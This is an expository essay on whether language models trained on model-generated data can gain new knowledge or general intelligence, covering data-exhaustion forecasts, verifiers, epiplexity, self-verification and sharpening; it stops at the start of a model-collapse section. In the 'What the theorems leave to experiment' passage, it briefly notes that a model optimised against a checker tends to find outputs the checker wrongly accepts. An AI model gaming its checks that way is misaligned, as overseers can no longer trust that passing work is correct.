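# Whether AI systems trained on AI-generated data could reach general intelligence or open-ended novelty

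## What the question asks: AI-generated data, general intelligence and novelty

AI-generated data, also called synthetic data, is training material produced by an AI model, such as essays, computer programs, problems, solutions, and records of a model's attempts at tasks. Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn to continue a text one piece at a time) first trained them on human writing. Many now also train them on model outputs, sometimes in amounts that rival the human-written data. People disagree about how far this can go. Some hold that a model trained on model outputs can only rearrange or degrade what humans put in. Others hold that such training can yield knowledge nobody had before, and perhaps general intelligence, if something sorts the good outputs from the bad or if the model can try things and see what happens.

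The answer matters for how fast AI could advance. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a scenario popular among people who expect rapid progress, in which AI systems learn to do AI research and within months generate the data and practice environments that train their successors. The article argues that a shortage of suitable data would slow this considerably. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that a shortage would slow progress but argues that it would not stop it, because an AI good enough at research could devise a learning method that needs no more examples than a human does.

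### The stock of human text

Developers have usually improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text, but the supply of public human-written text is finite. The best-known forecast of when training sets would catch up with that supply is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which initially gave a date of 2024 for high-quality text. In a June 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a word or piece of a word, equal on average to about 0.8 English words. They expected developers to be using the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

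Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds some 510 trillion tokens. They assumed that developers can use between 10% and 40% of this without harming a model, and they multiplied that usable share by up to five because a model can profit from several passes over the same text. The largest training sets of 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach roughly 330 trillion tokens in 2028, the year in which the forecast has the stock running out. A second projection, based on the growth of computing power, also went into the result. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the forecast, attributes the shift from its earlier date of 2024 to other researchers' findings that carefully filtered web pages can serve as well as books and papers, and that repetition does less harm than people had thought. The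 date also depends on how developers choose to train. They often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. If they did this by a factor of five, the stock would last until 2027, and by a factor of a hundred, only until 2025.

The forecast window has now opened, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock the largest companies have used, since developers rarely release their training data. In *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*, Rogelberg (2025) reported Musk's January 2025 claim that AI training had exhausted human knowledge in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate gives that claim little support. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), however, describes leading developers as moving from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of data. The shortage affects some languages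 sooner than others. Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects that synthetic data and non-text data will together allow developers to overcome the shortage.

Two open projects have used this remedy. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models. The team trained four of them on a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for this first stage of training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. That project generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were web text that a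 model had rephrased. Both corpora are far smaller than 300 trillion tokens, so neither team had run out of web text. The K2 Team wanted kinds of text that are scarce on the web, above all step-by-step reasoning.

AI-generated data still originates with people. Even the wholly synthetic corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) was derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

### Four ways to train on model outputs

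A language model starts with pretraining, in which developers take a network with arbitrary initial settings and adjust it, over trillions of tokens, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to answer questions or carry out tasks. Later stages of training often use a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct or good. The verifier may be a calculator, a set of tests for a program, or another model. The output's score from this check is called a reward, and further training adjusts the model to increase it.

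"Training on synthetic data" can mean at least four procedures, and people often apply a finding about one to another where it does not hold. To see how they differ, suppose a model writes ten solutions to the problem 17 × 24. Seven end in 408, the right answer, and three end in 398.

The crudest procedure is to imitate all ten. A developer puts them into a training set, and a new model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. Both the examples and the only standard of quality come from a model. Nothing marks 398 as wrong, so the new model will tend to write it about three times in ten. Most of the synthetic text in *K2-Horizon* is of this sort. The team collected about 250 million mathematical problems, had two models from other developers write solutions, and did not compare the solutions with reference answers. It also did not run the programs that models wrote. The team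 argues that a model learns from each of the thousands of tokens in a document, so a slip such as 2+2=5 spoils only one of them, and the tokens around it still teach notation and technique. A strict filter would discard all of that. The team removed only texts that were defective as a whole, such as solutions that broke off or got stuck in loops. This argument works for random errors. It is weaker where the writing model makes the same mistake every time, because the new model then learns the mistake consistently and more data will not average it out.

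Imitating filtered output adds one step. A calculator checks the ten solutions, the developer deletes the three that end in 398, and the new model imitates the seven that remain. Although a model still wrote the examples, the correction comes from the calculator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, presents the general pattern as a loop in which a generator expands a small set of seed examples and the results are then filtered and scored. However, a filter corrects only what it inspects. A solution that reads "17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408" contains two mistakes that cancel out, so it passes a check of the final answer.

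The filter can also be a model. For one part of its corpus, the K2 Team had two copies of a model simulate a lesson. The "student" was given only the problem, while the "teacher" also had the reference answer and was told not to reveal it. The team kept the 8.1 million dialogues that the teacher ended within a hundred turns. Lessons grew longer when the team made the teacher reason less, but the team has not checked whether the students made more mistakes or the teacher failed to recognise correct work.

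Much of the alarm about synthetic data comes from confusing these first two procedures. Model collapse is the loss of rare content, diversity or accuracy over successive generations of models. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* (2024) points out that the experiments behind the fear of collapse trained models repeatedly on unchecked outputs and discarded the human originals, whereas companies check and curate their synthetic data. The K2 Team's practice fits neither description exactly, because most of its synthetic pretraining text is unchecked, but its models learn from that text alongside trillions of tokens of human text.

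In reinforcement learning on its own attempts, a model also learns from its failures. The model writes its ten solutions, the calculator gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so. One common version scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. Here seven of the ten solutions are right, so the average is 0.7, and each right solution scores +0.3 and each wrong one −0.7. If all ten had been right, or all ten wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The model being trained generates the examples, so they change as it changes, while the verifier supplies the correction. When the check is automatic, this method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Researchers test whether it adds abilities that the base model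 lacked by measuring pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

A model that learns by acting in an environment receives more than a mark for its answer. Suppose it is asked to multiply 17 by 24 and guesses 398, then writes and runs a one-line program that prints 408. The record now contains a line that the computer wrote. Or suppose it is asked how many seats are in a hall with 17 rows of 24, and it looks up the plan and finds that a pillar takes the place of two seats. The answer is 406, which no check on the multiplication could have shown. So the examples come partly from the model and partly from its environment, and the correction comes from the results of its actions.

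Developers can use such records for imitation or for reinforcement learning, and in practice they combine the two. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained specialists in five domains by letting the model use a sandbox (an isolated computer) or a search engine, or talk with a simulated user, after which a verifier scored the outcome. A sandbox is more independent than a simulated user played by another model, because the sandbox returns what a program really did, while the simulated user returns more model output.

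In a closed loop, the model produces both the examples and the judgements of their quality, and nothing independent corrects them. Outside correction is any signal, such as human data, a program run or an experiment, that can prove the model wrong and does not come from its own outputs. It is easy to get for a problem like 17 × 24. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names creative writing, strategic planning and the framing of scientific hypotheses as fields where it is hard or impossible to get, and describes training separate verifier models for them as still largely theoretical. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists simulation and interaction among the sources of data that developers could expand quickly by spending more on computing.

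### Grades of novelty

People who disagree about whether models produce anything new often have different kinds of novelty in mind, some more significant than others. The least significant is a new string, a sequence of symbols that nobody has written before. A model that multiplies two random forty-digit numbers will almost certainly write one.

A new combination puts familiar parts together in an unfamiliar way. To create programming exercises, the K2 Team combined 1,304 existing implementations of algorithms and data structures with settings such as difficulty, style and field of application. This gave about 66 billion possible combinations, from which a model wrote 259 million exercises. Even exercises on the same concept shared on average only 1% of their five-word sequences. The exercises were not copies, but every algorithm in them was already in a public repository.

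A new result reached by known methods has to be true as well as new. For example, perhaps nobody has ever asked whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. A standard test will settle this, and the answer is a small piece of new knowledge. A new method or concept is rarer and changes which questions people can answer. One example is the idea of calculating with remainders, which the standard tests for primes use.

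The borders between these grades are not sharp. A new method may turn out to be a surprising combination of old ones, and much respectable human science consists of new results by known methods. But the distinction shows where the disagreement lies. A sceptic who holds that models only recombine can consistently accept new strings, new combinations, and even new results if the method was already in the training data, but a new method would be harder to reconcile with that view. The distinction also shows where outside correction is needed, since a result has to be correct as well as new, which a string does not.

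### Open-endedness

A single discovery, of whatever grade, does not show that a system will go on making them. The property of producing new things without end is called open-endedness, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave it a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be theorems, designs, game strategies or anything else. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

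- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later artifact T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t and requires that every future artifact be followed eventually by one that is even less predictable. The second holds the artifact fixed and requires that the observer predict it better after seeing more of the history. A system that meets both conditions keeps producing artifacts that the observer can't yet predict well but can learn to predict better.

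Each condition rules out cases that the other allows. A television showing uniform random noise is learnable under this definition but not novel, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise, and after that no later frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, every switch brings a surprise, so the output is novel. But it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

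A fixed repertoire fails in the same way as the uniform noise, because an observer who can model all of it eventually has nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues apply this to the language models of 2024, which had learned from fixed datasets and so could not be endlessly novel to any observer able to model the same data. They add two qualifications that matter for AI-generated data. First, developers retrain models on fresh material, including records of the models' interactions with people and the world, so the dataset is not truly fixed. Second, a model responds to the text it is given, so it could in principle keep recombining ideas without limit if some external measure of validity guided it.

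Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In another example from Hughes and colleagues, a system keeps designing aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aeronautical engineering, who finds the designs both surprising and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which finds the designs unpredictable but learns nothing from them, or for an alien who knows so much about the subject that no design is surprising. The answer also depends on the observer's memory and the period considered. Someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles may find the series open-ended until they start to forget earlier articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, gets less from the article on the chain rule, and the series stops being learnable. AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, began to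 show less novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period.

The definition does not require artifacts to be true or useful. Truth and usefulness enter only through the measure of error, which depends on what the observer chooses to predict, so a system could meet the definition under one choice and fail it under another. The two conditions also cover all future artifacts, so no finite run of successes can establish that a system is open-ended without limit. Experiments can show whether novelty has run out so far.

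### General intelligence as a separate claim

Definitions of general intelligence differ. Hughes and colleagues, following the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic test, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The scenarios of rapid progress that began the dispute imply a third standard, because their decisive achievement is an algorithm that learns a new field as efficiently as a person does. A system that had practised nearly everything could meet the first standard and still fail the third. The common idea is competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial superhuman intelligence goes further, to performance that no human can match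 on a wide range of tasks.

Novelty is different from all of this, as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, shows. It learned largely by playing against itself, and it found strong moves that professionals would hardly ever have considered. Players who studied its games did better against it, but further training kept producing strategies that could beat them. Hughes and colleagues therefore count it as open-ended for human observers. Yet it could only play Go. They note that self-play of this kind cannot by itself make scientific discoveries that require insight from several distant fields. They also note that Go's human-invented rules kept the search manageable and its results understandable.

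General ability without originality is the more familiar case. Most people can learn a new job, find their way around a strange city and follow an unfamiliar argument, but most never devise a new method in any science. A machine like this would meet the human-level definition of general intelligence. More demanding definitions make generality and novelty harder to separate. A machine that must do most economically valuable work would have to do some research, and Hughes and colleagues maintain that a superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended. At the human level, though, proving a new theorem does not show that a model could manage an unfamiliar office, and good marks in every school subject do not show that it could produce new mathematics.

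## Theory: what a model can and cannot gain from its own outputs

The theoretical case against training on model outputs starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose that someone tosses a coin out of sight. A witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result, and a journalist who has heard only the witness writes an article about it. Call the toss X, the report Y and the article Z. These form a chain, because X can affect Z only through Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reveals about X. Seeing the coin would be worth 1 bit, while the witness's report is worth 0.53 bits. The data-processing inequality is

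I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

So the article carries at most 0.53 bits of information about the toss, however good the journalist is, and a thousand articles by the same journalist together carry no more.

For a language model, X is some fact about the world, Y is the training data and Z is whatever the model writes. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) states the bound in a form that also includes background information and allows the procedure to use its own random numbers. If the training data and background information do not settle the boiling point of a new compound, the model cannot settle it by writing about it, however much or how confidently it writes, and training a successor on that text does not help.

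This theorem limits the total information about X that anyone can extract from the data, but it doesn't prevent an output from being better than every individual contribution to the data. If three witnesses err independently and each is right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time, even though it contains no more information than their three reports together. A model that has learned from millions of authors starts in a similar position.

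The inequality also applies only to what remains uncertain given the data. The product of 17 and 24 is always 408, so in Claude Shannon's information theory there is no information about it left to gain. The inequality therefore puts no limit on a model learning to multiply.

### Perfect imitation

A successor could, then, be better than its predecessor without breaking any law of information. Plain imitation does not aim at such a successor, however. Write Q for the predecessor's distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each possible text, and R for the successor's. Training adjusts R to reduce the average loss on texts drawn from Q, and this loss splits into two parts:

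average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how unpredictable the predecessor's texts are, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R departs from Q. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the predecessor.

The model in the earlier example answers 17 × 24 with 408 seven times in ten and otherwise with 398. A successor trained on its answers has an average loss of 0.88 bits per answer if it copies these proportions. A successor that writes 408 eight times in ten is more accurate, but its loss is 0.92 bits, and further training on those answers would push it back towards seven in ten.

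Zenil and colleagues conclude that training a model to match its own output distribution does not in itself make the model better. They are arguing against the idea that a model starts to improve itself when it writes its successor's training data. More generations do not help, because each has the same optimum as the last. In practice, successors do drift, because training is never exact and a finite sample of outputs loses some diversity on average, but nothing in the procedure makes this drift an improvement.

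Zenil and colleagues describe this thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem, and they now say two stronger claims go too far. One is that the share of outside data must stay above some fixed minimum in every generation. The other is that the data-processing inequality does not apply to algorithmic priors, which favour explanations that a short computer program can generate. Such a prior changes the order in which a learner tries explanations but adds no observations. They also reject the idea that repeated training removes a fixed amount of entropy at every step, since a model that almost always gives the same output has hardly any entropy left.

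A small experiment illustrates the main claim. A search program was given the first eight bits of a binary sequence and had to find which of 11,250 rules had generated it. In the closed loop, the program chose a rule that fitted the bits, used it to generate another bit, added that bit to its evidence and repeated this for 14 cycles. It then predicted the continuation with 54% accuracy, little better than a coin toss, and had found the right rule for one of 48 sequences. When each new bit came from a randomly chosen position in the true sequence instead, accuracy rose to 99% and the program found 42 of the 48 rules. When it could choose the position where its leading candidates' predictions differed most, it found all 48, in an average of about five cycles instead of seven.

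The design almost guarantees the main result, because two of the loops received true bits and the closed loop received none. The experiment also didn't use a language model. It is still instructive because the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence the program had accepted in all three loops, so internal consistency gave no sign of which loop was failing. A learner that could choose its questions also learned more from the same source of correction.

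### How much outside data is enough

A loop that receives some outside data behaves differently, and Zenil and colleagues analyse the simplest case. Let P be a fixed outside distribution, such as human text, and let Q(s) be the model's distribution at step s, counting from zero. At each step the next model learns from a mixture in which a share a(s) comes from P and the rest from the current model:

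Q(s+1) = a(s) P + (1 − a(s)) Q(s).

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q(s+1) − P = (1 − a(s)) (Q(s) − P).

Each step thus multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a(s), so the error after t steps is the initial error times the product of these factors. If the share is always 10%, the error after t steps is 0.9^t of its initial size, which falls below 1% after 44 steps.

The interesting question is what happens when the share shrinks towards zero, as it would if model output grew faster than human writing. With a(s) = 1/(s+2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The product is

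1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The error vanishes even though the share does too. With a(s) = 1/(s+2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the same kind of cancellation leaves (t+2)/(2(t+1)). This never falls below one half.

| Steps | Error left with a(s) = 1/(s+2) | Error left with a(s) = 1/(s+2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
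| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% |

The outside data eventually displace the initial error if the running total of the shares grows without limit. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 0.65.

In a simple example of the schedule that works, a developer starts with one unit of model output. At each step, the developer adds one unit of human text, discards nothing, and trains on all the text collected so far. The new human text makes up half of the training data at the first step, a third at the second, and 1% at the ninety-ninth, because the total keeps growing. By then, the original model output also makes up 1%.

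Training on finite samples adds noise. Zenil and colleagues give a second condition that is enough to control this noise, which is that the number of outside examples per step grows without limit, even as their share falls. For example, if the ninety-ninth training set held 10,000 examples and 1% came from outside, that would still be 100 outside examples.

The calculation assumes that every model copies its mixture perfectly and that P never changes, neither of which holds for real systems. A more important limit for this dispute is that the loop can at best reach P. If P is human text, outside data of this kind can keep a succession of models level with human writing but cannot take them past it. The share of outside data also doesn't describe every kind of correction. A proof checker, for example, contributes no text but can reject every false proof that a model writes.

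### What computation can add

The reply to the information argument starts with the multiplication example. The number 8,051 has only one set of prime factors, so in Shannon's terms someone who has the number already has all the information about them. Yet most people need some time to work out that they are 83 and 97. For a suitably chosen number of several hundred digits, no known method could find the factors on an ordinary computer in a practical time. Writing down the factors adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it is useful to anyone who could not have found them.

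Zenil and colleagues accept this reply and give a simple case in which the gain can be calculated. Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 drawers. Someone who can search all the drawers learns its position, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has time to open only half of them learns all 10 bits if the prize turns up and 1 bit if it doesn't, since half of the positions are then ruled out. The average is 5.5 bits. More searching therefore yields more information, even though the contents of the drawers stay the same.

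They also tested this with their binary sequences. The program always received the same 16 bits, but the researchers let it search through rules with longer descriptions. A predictor that averaged over all the rules that fit those bits reached 75% accuracy on the continuation, while a small neural network trained to predict the next bit stayed at 54%. The comparison favors the search because its list of candidate rules included the right one, and the network had no such list. Still, the extra computation improved predictions without any new evidence.

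Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this intuition into a quantity. They imagine describing a dataset X in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain. The program must run within a time limit T. Among all such programs P, they pick the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average length of the corrections. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the same observer.

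A long row of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy and low epiplexity, since a tiny program predicts it exactly. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy is still 256 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, an observer with limited time faces entropy close to a million bits and epiplexity close to zero. For that observer, the computation has added a lot of randomness but almost nothing that can be learned.

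Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can also create learnable structure. Such an automaton is a row of black or white cells that all update at once, each following the same fixed rule based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the patterns were periodic and the model soon learned all there was to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation does not determine how much there is to learn from the output.

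Giving an observer more computing power can also reduce the amount of structure it learns. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let a model write out the intermediate rows instead of jumping to the last one. Above a certain amount of computing power, this model did better than the one that jumped ahead, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Much of the structure that weaker models had learned was a set of shortcuts for observers without enough computing power to do the full calculation. Such shortcuts can still be useful, as chemistry is to people who cannot solve the equations of quantum mechanics for every molecule.

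### How far this answers the objection

The epiplexity argument shows that synthetic data can teach a model something even if the information in it was already present. A real learner has limited time, and a calculation can make usable what was previously only implicit. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that physics simulations do this with structure implicit in the underlying physical model. The argument is weaker on three other points.

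The structure a model learns from data may not be relevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format was harder to predict and had more epiplexity, since the model had to reconstruct how the game had gone. Models trained on it were later much better at judging which side had the better position, but only equally good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. Their measurements are also approximate. The method that needs less compute takes the area under the training-loss curve above its final level, and it generally gives a figure several times that of the more rigorous method. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exists is also modest, showing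 only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

A harder problem is that the automata differ from a language model learning from its own text, because what a learner can gain from generated data depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that a risk model can learn a good deal from a simulated market crisis, but the epiplexity of the data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. In a closed loop, the predecessor is the simulator. If the successor starts as a copy of it and has the same computing time per word, it already has an efficient program for producing that text and has nothing more to learn from it.

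The reply from computation therefore seems to work only when the data contain something the learner could not easily have worked out for itself. One way to achieve this is to use more computation to produce an answer than the learner will use to give it. A model might work through 17 × 24 over twenty lines and get 408, and its successor might then learn to give the answer at once. Another way is to run a hard calculation backwards, which can take little computation. A program might multiply two large primes, then present the product as a problem and the factors as its solution. Finzi and colleagues accordingly advise against generating data with functions that are simple and quick to invert.

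They give another reason why a model that imitates data can learn more than was used to produce it. A mystery writer may choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards. A model trained to predict the culprit's name in the last chapter has to infer it from the clues, which the writer never had to do. In a related experiment, the researchers generated sequences from known probabilities and hid some of those probabilities from the model. The model learned to infer them from the sequence, although the program that generated the data made no such inference.

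The argument is strong for human text, because people leave much of what they know off the page. It is weaker for model text, because a language model calculates each word from the words before it, and a successor of the same size can learn to repeat that calculation. It is somewhat stronger when the text omits something the first model had, such as a long chain of reasoning or the reference answer that the K2 Team gave only to the "teacher" in its simulated lessons.

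The original objection holds for facts that the available data don't imply, because no amount of computation can reveal them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines epiplexity both as the structure a bounded learner can extract and as the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. Computation can increase the first, but the second remains subject to the data-processing inequality. More computation can help with most questions in mathematics, games and programming, because their rules imply the answers. Questions about a drug's side effects mostly require new data from a trial.

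### What selection adds

A checker changes what the successor imitates. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at hard problems, 100 of them are correct, and the checker accepts all 100. If it never accepts a wrong attempt, the accepted set is entirely correct. If it accepts 1% of the 9,900 wrong attempts, the set includes 99 wrong attempts and is about 50% correct. If it accepts 10% of them, the set includes 990 wrong attempts and is only about 9% correct.

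In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, c the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and e the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The accepted set is then correct in the proportion

pc / (pc + (1 − p)e).

Checking multiplies the odds, the number of correct attempts for each wrong one, by c/e. A checker that accepts only half of the correct attempts, rather than all of them, halves the odds, and the developer can compensate for the smaller yield by generating more attempts. Wrong acceptances do more harm because e can vary so widely. Raising e from one in a thousand to one in ten divides the odds by a hundred.

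A checker that is good enough for easy problems can fail on hard ones. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the checker that accepts 1% of incorrect attempts yields a set that is 9% correct instead of 50%. For at least half of the accepted set to be correct, e has to be roughly as small as p, so the checker must be more accurate on harder problems. No checker can help if the model never produces a correct attempt.

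Whether repeating the procedure brings further gains depends on whether the checker makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose each successor exactly reproduces the accepted set, and take the checker with e = 10%. If its mistakes are random each time, the share of correct attempts rises from 1% to 9%, then to 50%, then to 91%. But if the checker always accepts the same wrong solutions, those are the ones that survive the first round. Later rounds remove none of them, and the share stays at 9%.

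Using a checker to select a model's outputs does not conflict with the data-processing inequality, for reasons that depend on the checker. A laboratory instrument adds information about the world that did not come through the original data, while a calculator or proof checker adds computation. Zenil and colleagues count the checker as part of the learning system in both cases, so they do not regard self-play in chess as a counterexample to their argument. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, generated all its own training games, but the rules determined who won.

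### When the model checks itself

Since checking is often easier than solving, a model might be able to act as its own checker. In 2024 two groups of researchers gave this possibility a precise form. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in quality that results from reweighting a model's answers by a verifier's scores. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers from a model f, and f′ for the same model after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted those answers. Then

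gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f).

With the checkers above, the gap would be 99, 49 or 8 percentage points. If a new model learns to reproduce the filtered answers with a small error, it improves by at least the gap minus that error. The most interesting case is when f and g are the same model.

Song and colleagues measured this with base models from seven families, including Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote 128 answers to each mathematics problem and then graded each answer once. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, solved some of the problems but could not recognise their correct answers, so their gap was zero or less under nearly every grading method. Medium-sized models sometimes had a zero or negative gap when asked only for a verdict of correct or incorrect, but medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they graded with written reasoning.

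With suitable grading methods, the gap also grew with the amount of computing power used in pretraining, when measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. That is encouraging for self-improvement, since today's models have had far more pretraining than those of 2024. But the gap fell to zero after a handful of rounds, larger models reached that point no later than smaller ones, and the answers became less diverse along the way. Most of the models also gained nothing on information retrieval tasks, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date will find it no easier to recognise the right one than to produce it.

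A fixed blind spot would produce this pattern of early gains followed by none. Using another model as the checker may help, and Song and colleagues found larger gaps with more capable verifiers. But different models may make the same mistakes. Zenil and colleagues had 26 openly available language models predict simple digit sequences and examined how their predictions departed from those of an ideal mixture of rules. The departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and at 0.29 between models of different families. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and part of the correlation may be a by-product of the method. If the finding is confirmed, using a different language model as the judge makes the correction only partly independent.

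### Sharpening

A model may not need to grade its answers to improve if it is already more confident in the good ones. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is more confident in. They describe the model as having hidden knowledge, because its confidence can correlate with quality even when its best responses are hard to generate.

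A model's likeliest responses can be hard to generate because choosing the likeliest word at each step does not always produce the likeliest response. Suppose a model begins an answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A", two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After "B", there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A procedure that picks the likeliest first word chooses "A" and misses the likeliest answer. Finding that answer requires looking further ahead, and long texts have an enormous number of possible continuations. Huang and colleagues therefore consider training the model on its own high-certainty responses so that it learns to produce them directly.

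Sharpening, which means favouring a model's likelier outputs, can make an imitator better than the people it imitates. Suppose that in a certain chess position human players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that copies them faithfully also chooses the best move 40% of the time. If it squares all the probabilities and rescales them, it chooses the best move 73% of the time, and if it always plays the most frequent move, it chooses the best move every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) reported this effect with real games. Chess models trained to imitate human players sometimes played better than all of the players in their training data. The paper attributed this to low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the move probabilities in this way.

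Sharpening works like the majority verdict of the three witnesses and has the same weakness. If half of the players fall into a well-known trap and 40% find the best move, sharpening makes the model fall into the trap every time. It helps when mistakes are scattered, but it reinforces any mistake that is more common than the best move. It also has no further effect once the model always gives its most likely response. Still, sharpening is a counterexample to the view that a model can never do better than its sources, and it needs no outside correction after the original training. It does not contradict the argument about perfect imitation, because it changes the model's distribution instead of reproducing it.

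The 2024 work thus supported a limited form of self-improvement, and later research has mostly studied its limits. *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines the generation-verification gap for factual knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, reviewed systems that revise their own answers, instructions or code. They found that most of these loops level off quickly, that flawed self-assessment can reinforce mistaken beliefs, and that even the more sophisticated systems still depend on external benchmarks. Their review contains no new measurements of these loops, but its findings agree with what Song and colleagues had seen in weaker models.

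### What the theorems leave to experiment

These results do not establish how good any actual source of correction is. The effect of selection depends on c and e, which differ between checkers and have to be measured, as does the degree to which a checker's mistakes coincide with the model's. All three may also change during training, because a model rewarded by a checker tends to find outputs that the checker wrongly accepts. For example, a set of program tests that catches 99% of ordinary bugs could catch a much smaller share of the bugs in code from a model optimised against those tests for a million rounds.

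The theorems also do not establish how widely a correction applies. The rules of chess can correct a player indefinitely, but only at chess. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the difficult case for general self-improvement, because a system that is to make discoveries in unfamiliar fields must also devise new tests without making them easier for itself to pass. General self-improvement therefore depends heavily on whether skills learned with a reliable checker carry over to work without one. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, but it cannot grade a business plan, and no theorem about information determines whether practising a million proofs will help a model write a better business plan.

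## Experiments on repeated training on model outputs

A successor that copied its predecessor perfectly would neither gain nor lose anything, but real successors learn imperfectly from finite samples. Several groups of researchers have measured what happens as the errors accumulate. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), which established the term "model collapse" that they had introduced in a preprint a year earlier. They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of what it learned, from a late stage, in which its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

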